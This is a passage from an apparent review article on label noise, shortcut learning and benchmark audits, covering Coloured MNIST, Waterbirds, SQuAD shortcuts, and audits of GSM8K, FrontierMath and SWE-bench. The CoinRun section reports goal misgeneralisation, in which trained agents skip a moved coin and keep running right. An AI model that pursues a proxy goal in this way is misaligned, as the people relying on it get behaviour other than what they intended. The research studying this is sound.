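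The order of the steps is also essential. Because the colour follows the recorded label, it carries information about the label errors that the shape does not. If it followed the digit's true class instead, the same 25% of flipped labels would reduce the colour rule's training accuracy to 67.5%, below the 75% for shape. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour follows the true class and the relation between image and label is the same in all three sets.

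Arjovsky and colleagues' version also shows the benefit of testing against clean labels. On new images made like the training images, with the same noise, colour scores 85% and shape 75%, so an in-distribution test ranks the shortcut, colour, above shape. If the tester replaced the recorded labels with the true classes, shape would score 100% and colour 67.5%, reversing the ranking with the same images and models. The formula for random label errors does not apply here, because the colour rule tends to be wrong on the same images that are mislabelled.

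### "Accuracy on the wrong line"

Many studies have found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, an ordinary test can help identify the models that will perform best in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated when the relationship reverses.

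Their theory concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add the results, and choose one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The features fall into two separate groups, which they call the signal and nuisance subspaces. The signal features determine the right answer perfectly, and the nuisance features are irrelevant to it. The shift, meaning a change of conditions, affects only the nuisance features.

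A model that gave the nuisance features no weight would be immune to the shift. The theorem shows when a trained model is vulnerable, and it requires three conditions:

- The model uses N nuisance features, and the size of each of their weights is between τ and M.
- On average, the shift pushes the total down, by at least γ for each unit of nuisance weight.
- The model is not too confident. For items that it places in the positive class, the largest total before the shift, C, is at most τγN.

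For any such item, if the shift affects each feature independently and its random variation is limited by a number σ, the probability that the model changes its answer is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = N(τγ − C/N)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, when τ = M = 1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 10, a model that uses 50 nuisance features has Γ = 0.25 and changes its answer at least 22% of the time. With 100 features, Γ is 4.5 and the figure is at least 99%. It rises because many small effects in the same direction add up, while their random variations partly cancel.

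Label noise changes the weights a model learns. If a picture of a cow is labelled "camel", the signal features still point to "cow", so a model can fit the label only by using irrelevant details, or nuisance features, such as the shape of a cloud. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, a model that fits every training label exactly with the smallest possible weights must give at least one nuisance feature a substantial weight. They call fitting the wrong labels in this way memorisation.

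A simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features tested the theory. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. When all the training labels were correct, more data improved both. Both test sets were correctly labelled, so cleaning the test labels would not have revealed the problem.

The simulation shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often it does. After training each model, the experimenters chose a shift that pushed against that model's weights. Real changes in lighting or location are not aimed at a model in this way. As the experimenters turned the shift away from the worst direction, the positive relationship between the two accuracies gradually returned.

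The experiments on images used other kinds of shift. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a version of Coloured MNIST until the networks made no training errors. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but at higher noise rates one tended to fall as the other rose.

They then trained about 400 models to identify what satellite images showed, such as a military facility. In 90% of the training images, they paired certain categories with certain regions of the world, so region became a shortcut. They also made the labels wrong with a probability of 50%. The out-of-distribution test used images from a later period. Among models that memorised the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

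The comparisons show that neither the wrong labels nor the shortcut, the link between region and category, was enough by itself to produce this result. When the labels were correct and the link was kept, the relationship was positive. It was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the models stopped short of memorising them. When the labels were noisy and the link was removed, there was almost no relationship.

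This counts against studying generalisation only with clean training data. A researcher who did so with the satellite images would have found that in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy well, and might have relied on it to choose between models trained on noisy data. But an error rate of 50% is extreme, and the experiment does not show at what lower rate the relationship would have turned negative.

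Removing the wrong labels before training is an obvious remedy, but it can be hard to tell a wrong label from an unusual example. A model may have difficulty with both a mislabelled photograph and a correctly labelled dog drawn in an unfamiliar style. A program that discards every example the model has difficulty with might therefore discard the cows on beaches, which would have taught the model not to rely on grass.

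Shortcuts can also make wrong labels look right. If most lions in a set of photographs are tawny, another tawny animal mislabelled "lion" may not stand out. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) therefore compared images across conditions, where such coincidences are less likely to persist. They tested this on rotated digits after switching 30% of the labels within easily confused pairs such as 1 and 7. A method that compared digits only with others at the same angle left 75.7% of labels correct, and the resulting model was 87.9% accurate at new angles. Comparing across angles left 98.1% of labels correct and raised that accuracy to 97.8%.

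### Shortcuts with perfect labels

Arjovsky and colleagues ended their paper with a conversation between two fictional students, one of whom suggests that ordinary training is especially useful when some available rule makes no errors, though it might need data from many environments. Clean labels and a fully informative core feature guarantee that such a rule exists, but not that training will find it.

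*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied why it might not. The paper defines a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks with five requirements. The core feature fully determines the answer and has the same distribution in training and testing. Within each class, the background is unrelated to the animal's particular shape. The background has only two values in training, and the model receives it separately from the core feature, so it does not have to disentangle them.

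Each requirement rules out a competing explanation. For example, if the core feature were only partly informative, a model might use the background to fill in the missing information, as it uses colour in Coloured MNIST. In an easy-to-learn task, the model doesn't need the background, so any reliance on it must have another cause.

The simplest such task has four kinds of item: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. One number represents the animal and another the background. Nagarajan and colleagues considered the maximum-margin classifier. An item's margin is how far the classifier's total lies on the correct side of zero, and the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training item a margin of at least 1. Linear classifiers approach this solution when trained for long enough on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly.

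On the four kinds of item, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, even if 99% of the cows are on grass. Any weight on the background would help with cows on grass but hurt with cows on sand, so the classifier would need extra weight on the animal to compensate. The task had become so clean that it no longer produced the failure it was meant to explain.

Nagarajan and colleagues reproduced the failure by restoring variation in the core feature. To separate real handwritten digits by shape with a margin of 1, a classifier needed larger weights as the number of images grew. They suspect that larger collections contain more rare and difficult images, but they did not prove this.

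This growth favours the shortcut. Separating all the images by shape requires large weights. A classifier can instead use the background for the majority, such as cows on grass, and rely on shape only as much as it needs to for the minority, such as cows on sand. This requires smaller weights because the minority contains fewer images. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

If r is the size of the shape weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the images, and the background takes the values +1 and −1, then the weight on the background satisfies

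1 − 2√r ≤ background weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then subtracts at least 1.2 from the margin of a majority image, so an image that had a margin of 1 ends up in the wrong class. When r = 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier ignores the background.

Training that stops early creates a separate problem, called a statistical skew. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. At the start, every item has about the same influence, so the background gains weight in proportion to the share of items where it matches the label minus the share where it doesn't. If it matches 90% of the time on the four-item task, the first adjustment gives it 80% as much weight as the animal.

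Further training reduces the background's share very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the share can require a million steps instead of a thousand. In this small example the animal still has more influence, so reversing the background would not cause errors, but a background signal stronger than any in training could. The task contains no wrong labels, degraded inputs or irrelevant details, so a model can rely partly on a shortcut without any of them.

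Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give an example in which relying on the shortcut does cause errors. Each item has 300 features. One is a core feature that perfectly predicts the label, one is a shortcut that is ten times larger, and 298 are random numbers. The shortcut matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A linear model trained on 1,000 correctly labelled items reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test.

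The reason is that the model was about 90% accurate on test items where the shortcut gave the right answer, but about 30% accurate on the others, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. The shortcut was wrong for 90% of the test items, so these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 36%.

The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large. It is wrong for some training items, but the model can fit those through their random features. With d such features, weights chosen to fit these items improve their margins by an amount that grows with d, but shift those of the other items by an amount that grows only with √d. With enough features, the model can memorise the items the shortcut gets wrong without misclassifying the rest.

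Puli and colleagues proved that, if there are enough features, the shortcut is large enough and the leftover group is small enough, the maximum-margin solution very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training items, so having more weights than items is not the only explanation. The theorem does not give numerical thresholds for its three conditions, so the experiment is needed to show that the effect occurs with 300 features.

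They also proved that changing the training goal would remove the problem. If the model must give every training item exactly the same margin, and there are fewer features than items, the only solution uses the core feature alone. Relying on the shortcut would give larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. Both theorems use the same data, so the difference comes from the training goal.

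Wrong labels would have obscured this useful diagnosis by offering another explanation for the failure. But only the labels in this task are clean. The model uses the 298 irrelevant random features to memorise the exceptions. Without them, the task reduces to the four kinds of item that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Removing every irrelevant feature from the benchmark would therefore have prevented this failure from appearing.

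### Limits of linear models and two-class noise

Most of these proofs concern linear models, but modern AI systems are not linear. Nagarajan and colleagues expected many other kinds of failure in deep networks and more complicated tasks, and stressed that even the simplest tasks had no single mechanism of failure. Experiments with planted shortcuts can test whether the proposed mechanisms also operate in trained networks.

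*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network trained on items that each contain a signal and random noise. The network first learns the signal and classifies even the mislabelled items by their true class. Later, it memorises some of the wrong labels. If 20% of one class and 30% of the other are mislabelled, its error on a test that reuses the training items' noise is then at least 10%, half the smaller rate. Stopping training at the end of the first stage avoids this, which fits the weaker but still positive relationship among the satellite models that did not memorise their labels. The proof depends on a particular balance between signal and noise, and a two-layer network is much simpler than a modern language model.

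The score formula also changes when there are more than two possible answers, because a wrong model and a wrong key may give different wrong answers. With k equally likely answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, label noise multiplies score differences between models by 1 − ηk/(k − 1). If 25% of the labels are wrong, a ten-point difference shrinks to five points with two answers, but only to about 7.2 points with ten.

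Uneven errors are a more serious problem for rankings. Suppose half the items are cows and half are camels, and the answer key mislabels 20% of the cows as camels but has no other errors. Model A labels every cow and 91% of the camels correctly, so its true accuracy is 95.5%. Model B labels 90% of the cows and every camel correctly, so its true accuracy is 95%. On this test, A scores 85.5% and B scores 87%, so the less accurate model ranks higher. A larger test with the same pattern of errors would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

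## Experiments that plant a shortcut or add noise

Proofs about linear models don't show how larger networks behave. Experimenters can study this by building a shortcut into the data, as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they coloured handwritten digits, or by adding a known amount of noise. Because they know the right answers and the wrong rule a model might learn, they can make test items for which that rule gives the wrong answer.

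### HappyFaces and Waterbirds

In 2022, the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, the collection of faces with words written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The expression and the word both match the label every time, so no algorithm could work out from these pictures alone which one its developers care about.

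Aligned AI therefore set a task in which the algorithm must learn both rules, producing one classifier for expressions and another for words. It also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling a single conflicting picture. The task gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. An earlier method, DivDis, worked best when about half the pictures conflicted, which is when the word doesn't help predict the expression.

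The task in Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection. The background is an imperfect shortcut, because most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, but some of each appear on the other background. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes 4,795 such images in four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background.

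Scoring the four groups separately reveals the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training gave 98.1% average accuracy when the groups had the same proportions as in training. The average fell to 88.1% when all four groups counted equally, and accuracy on the worst group was 70.7%. The size of the failure depends on the details of training, since *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports 60% for the minority groups.

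A classifier that follows the words in HappyFaces fits every labelled picture, so the collection tests how an algorithm handles a truly ambiguous goal. Waterbirds can't test this, because its exceptions show that the background is not the right rule. But those exceptions let researchers measure how well a training method learns from rare counterexamples. Waterbirds also looks more natural than HappyFaces, although its scenes are composites. Removing its exceptions would create a more natural-looking test with a perfect shortcut.

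### CoinRun

The same design works for agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well agents generalise. A program generates unlimited levels. The agent starts at the far left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In the original game the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward however many levels the agent played.

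Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, which they illustrate by altering the contrast of the images the agent sees. Degraded inputs and a moved coin therefore test for different failures, and an agent could pass either test and fail the other.

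The agent might instead have learned to head for a wall, because the coin in training was always next to one. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. The agent's movements and its reward estimates thus followed different shortcuts.

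A score alone could have hidden this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, which looks like partial success. But a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding enemies and lava. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, in which testers check how well a system can score without using the intended feature.

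Armstrong and colleagues also tested a method from Aligned AI, the company where two of them worked. The method used unlabelled experience from the new levels to generate two candidate goals, and a person then chose the right one. The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check why it worked.

A little variety in training also helped. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location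 until that area was quite large. The amount of variety that removes a shortcut in one noise-free environment is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed in another.

In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so something else must explain why the agent followed colour.

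### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right label in training. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it.

To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data with one core feature and one shortcut. Each feature was a number that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The core feature's sign predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut's sign did so equally often or less. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before combining the two features into one input. This made it more prominent without changing how often its sign was correct.

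Both features carried some information, so even an ideal classifier might use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore counted only the excess:

shortcut bias = model's reliance on the shortcut − best possible classifier's reliance on the shortcut

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were clearly biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in linear models.

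A mathematical analysis of a simplified nonlinear network gives the same pattern. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

aₛμₛ > a꜀μ꜀,

where a is a feature's amplification, μ is a number that rises with its predictivity, and the subscripts stand for shortcut and core. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less reliable feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, so this threshold should not be taken as a prediction for practical models.

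In the same analysis, amplifying a feature does not bias a linear network towards it. This seems to conflict with the finding of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied on a shortcut ten times larger than the core feature. The results may differ because Puli and colleagues' model could use irrelevant features to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, whereas Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two informative features. Two equally controlled experiments can therefore lead to different conclusions about linear models, depending on what their designers left out.

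The result also held for images. Hermann and colleagues first drew a square for the core feature and a circle for the shortcut, and coloured them according to the features' values. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even when it was less predictive than the square. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted, and both changes were much larger than for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each made the network better at recognising birds on unusual backgrounds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, smiling had a similar influence on networks trained to predict the label "attractive".

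The evidence that the effect runs in the same direction as in the artificial experiment is convincing. The test is less exact, though, because the researchers couldn't set the availability of a forest background to a chosen value such as 64. They had to infer that backgrounds were more available from the network's excess reliance on them, and then test that inference by altering the pictures.

Availability also has no agreed definition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) gives an exact formula for predictivity but notes that researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used a different measure of availability, which rose when the shortcut became more predictive. An experimenter using that measure could not vary availability and predictivity independently.

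### Training on noisy inputs and testing on clean ones

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a clean test to find out what models had learned from noisy data. Each input was a random string of zeros and ones, and a fixed rule determined its label from a few of the bits. After computing the label, the researchers flipped each bit with a certain probability, so the models trained on damaged strings that kept the correct labels for the originals. The test used undamaged strings.

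One rule, parity, depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd or even. Another, majority, gives 1 if at least half of the relevant bits are ones. The researchers also generated 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits.

| Rule | Did transformers recover it? | Best rule for predicting from noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three or five bits | Yes, reliably | The same rule |
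| Parity of four bits | In some training runs | The same rule |
| Majority of four bits | Usually not | A simpler rule |
| Random rules | Usually not | Usually a simpler rule |

Transformers did much better on the first two rules than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. On majority tasks with three or five relevant bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels.

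Noise can change which rule predicts best, as the majority of four bits shows. The true rule gives 1 when two or more bits are ones. Suppose that each bit has a 32% chance of being flipped, a rate the researchers used, and that a model is given a string with exactly one 1. The true rule applied to that string gives 0, but the original string had at least two ones with a probability of about 54%, so the best guess is 1. If the given string has no ones, that probability is 38%, and the best guess is 0. A model that predicts as well as possible from noisy strings will therefore learn "give 1 unless all four bits are 0". On clean strings, this is wrong for the four of the 16 combinations that have exactly one 1, or 25% of the time.

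Transformers that failed to recover random rules still had nearly the best achievable accuracy on new noisy strings, so a noisy in-distribution test would not have exposed this failure. The clean test showed that they had learned a different, simpler rule. But if the system will keep receiving noisy strings, a developer who rejected the simpler rule because of the clean test would choose a worse predictor. The clean test is the right one if the system will later need to apply the exact rule to undamaged inputs, as in arithmetic.

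Peters and colleagues argue that a preference for simple rules makes the problem worse. They constructed a case in which the true rule and a simpler one predicted noisy labels almost equally well, and transformers still learned the simpler one. When they added a penalty for simplicity to the training goal, transformers could learn the true rule, but only at a suitable penalty strength. The penalty did not generally help transformers learn the majority of four bits, where the simpler rule predicts noisy labels better than the true one. The experiments cover only independent bit flips in random strings, and many of the effects need higher noise rates than natural data may contain.

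### The indoor training effect

Noise in an agent's world can also interfere with learning. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compared agents in simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They added noise to the probabilities that determine what happens after each action, which made normally impossible events possible. They trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, then tested both in that same noisy game.

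In many cases the second agent did better, which is surprising because developers usually try to match training conditions to conditions of use. The researchers studied 60 game variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and nine of Breakout) at two levels of noise. They trained each agent for 1,000 games and averaged results over 500 agents. Where the second agent did better, the difference was statistically significant at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times. With 500 agents, however, even a small advantage can reach that level, so the p-value does not measure the size of the advantage.

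The effect also appeared without impossible events. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) describes a version in which the ghosts moved normally but were more likely to go up or down than left or right. Agents trained without this change still did better.

Bono and colleagues attribute the result to differences in exploration. They recorded which actions each agent had tried in each situation. When both agents had tried mostly the same actions, the one trained in the noise-free game did as well or better, perhaps because it could learn the rules without interference. When their experience differed more, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. Bono compares the second case to a tennis player who practises only forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

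The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The two agents' experience differed more, on average, in the games where the agent trained in the noisy game won. But the paper reports a correlation of +0.43 in Pac-Man between the difference in experience and the noise-free agent's lead. By the paper's definitions, a positive correlation would mean that the lead grew as experience diverged, which contradicts the explanation. Either the sign is a mistake or the relationship is more complicated than the paper suggests.

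Most of the experiments used tables of values for each situation and action rather than neural networks. A supplementary test with a neural network in Pac-Man gave consistent results, but Bono and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the findings extend to such methods and to real environments. The findings support clean training, at least in these games, and agree with Yu and colleagues' results for agents trained on office tasks. They do not support replacing noisy tests with clean ones, because the experiments needed a noisy test to show that clean training had helped.

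### Realistic tests that miss known shortcuts

Researchers often test for shortcuts with data from a different source, on the assumption that a shortcut will stop working there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption for models trained on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions, to answer a question by selecting words from a passage. Earlier research had identified several of these models' shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words that also appear in the question.

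The researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those a given shortcut could solve and those it could not. A model's drop in accuracy on the second group measured its reliance on the shortcut. They then ranked the models by average reliance on five shortcuts, and separately by accuracy on each of five out-of-distribution test sets. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

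| Test set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Accuracy lost without shortcuts after training on this set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings agree on about 90% of pairs of models. For NaturalQuestions, they agree on about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though its questions come from real users of a search engine. Choosing the top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could mean getting one that relies 23% more on shortcuts. An ordinary in-distribution test did better than two of the five out-of-distribution tests, but it had an advantage because the researchers measured reliance on shortcuts with the same SQuAD questions.

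One reason is that different data sets can share a shortcut, so a model that uses it can score well on both. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the other sets, the models also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, in some cases about five times as heavily. But shared shortcuts don't explain the whole pattern, because models trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test for revealing them. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affected the scores. Realistic questions can vary in irrelevant ways, and a test may end up measuring how well models cope with that variation.

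### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Štefánik and colleagues could check these test sets only against shortcuts that other researchers had already found. Planted shortcuts have the same limitation, because somebody has to think of them first. CoinRun had unlimited varied levels and a perfectly clear reward, yet an agent could complete them all without learning to look for the coin, and researchers saw this failure only when they thought to move the coin.

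A data set with one planted shortcut can contain others. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found a second shortcut in Waterbirds. Because the large majority of the birds are landbirds, a network could reduce its errors early in training by favouring "landbird", whatever the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mixture of species within the minority groups, and most existing methods became notably less accurate on the worst group. High scores on the original groups had not shown that these methods could handle a different change in the same kind of picture.

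A test is also easier to game when competitors know the shortcut in advance. A competitor could crop the HappyFaces pictures and train one classifier on the faces and another on the words. Both might score well, but the competitor, rather than the algorithm, would have identified the two features, so the method would be no use for an unknown shortcut.

A failure on a planted test is therefore more informative than a pass. If an agent runs past the moved coin, the testers have found a definite fault, but if it collects the coin, they have ruled out only one shortcut. A test that puts cows on beaches will expose a classifier that relies on grass, but a classifier that relies on ear tags will get full marks if every cow in the test wears one.

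## Audits: what appears when wrong answers are removed

Experimenters who plant a shortcut know the right answers because they made the data. But most benchmarks contain questions and answers that people wrote or collected, some of which are wrong. In an audit, reviewers recheck the questions and the answer key, repair or remove the faulty items, and score the models again. This removes the apparent mistakes that faulty items caused, so the mistakes that remain are probably the model's own.

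### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues audited fifteen benchmarks that researchers had largely abandoned. The best models had levelled off at 90% to 95%, and many people assumed that errors in the answer keys explained the remaining mistakes. The tests ranged from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension and questions about photographs, and included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

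To save time, the auditors inspected by hand only the questions that at least one of several language models got wrong according to the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed badly written questions, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning tests on which a reliable model should score 100%.

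Excluding the photograph questions, which they relabelled from scratch, the auditors removed 310 of 3,062 questions and changed the recorded answer to only 26, so most of the faults were in the questions rather than the answer key. Reading comprehension was the worst category, losing 193 of 750 questions. Three logic tests lost only nine of 600 questions, because programs had generated the questions from fixed rules.

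The effect on the models' apparent mistakes varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average mistakes per model, original | Average mistakes per model, cleaned | Share of mistakes due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The common assumption was thus mostly right about SVAMP, half right about GSM8K and wrong about Winograd.

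After removing the faulty questions, the auditors could look for patterns in the remaining mistakes. One reading question asked which of two events happened second, and several models answered with the first. The auditors generated more questions of the same form, and three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) failed more than 85% of them. Some correctly stated which event came first and then gave that event as the answer.

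The other pattern was unnecessary rounding after division. When asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failures may not occur in later ones. The procedure is still a good example of diagnosis, because the audit suggested a cause and a purpose-built set of clean questions confirmed that the failure was systematic.

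The method cannot find a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key. Some of the cleaned tests are also small. A model that gets 1% of questions wrong has about a 37% chance of answering 100 in a row correctly, so a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of reliability.

### An earlier survey, and a change of order

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers judged each flagged item selected for review and confirmed label errors in about half of these items. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings.

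For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed that 2,916 of 50,000 images, or about 6%, were mislabelled. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the program had not flagged and judged 16% of them to be mislabelled too. The true error rate may therefore be closer to 20%.

Correcting the known errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The ranking changed greatly only on the 1,428 images for which workers checking the labels agreed on a different one. On these images, NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the annotators' habitual mistakes. When they raised the share of these mislabelled images in the test set from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the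 larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

This fits the mathematics of label noise, in which random errors shrink the differences between models but systematic errors can reverse them. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the researchers used a ResNet-50 to find the errors in ImageNet. The group of 1,428 includes only images for which workers preferred the label suggested with that model's help. This may have favoured similar models, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

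### Three audits from 2026

Recent benchmarks are much harder, and their answers are harder to check. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check the flags. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version of June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

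In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a model receives a description of a fault in real software and must fix the code. It passes if the new code passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these still had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

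OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers in a separate review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

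The three headline figures use different denominators, so the last column below converts them to shares of the whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items that the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The full set, with AI assistance | 147 of 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | About 82 of 138 | At least 16% |
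| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 of 286 | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% cannot be generalised to all of SWE-bench Verified, since tasks with unfair tests are the ones a capable model would keep failing. In both coding audits, the tasks that were not examined may also have faults. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure, helped fund FrontierMath, and has access to part of it. Most FrontierMath problems are private, so outsiders cannot check the corrections.

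Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relays Epoch's newsletter, reports that all scores rose after the FrontierMath corrections and that the order of models stayed similar. It gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the hardest problems before the corrections and 72.5% after them, which would mean going from about 17 of 48 private problems to about 30 of 41. Epoch had corrected only 12 of the hardest problems that it kept, so nearly every correction would have had to turn a failure into a success to produce that gain. Differences between the two runs may account for some of it.

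If the secondhand account is right, the old version ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much they could do. The full ImageNet ranking was similarly stable.

### Noise that invents failures and noise that hides them

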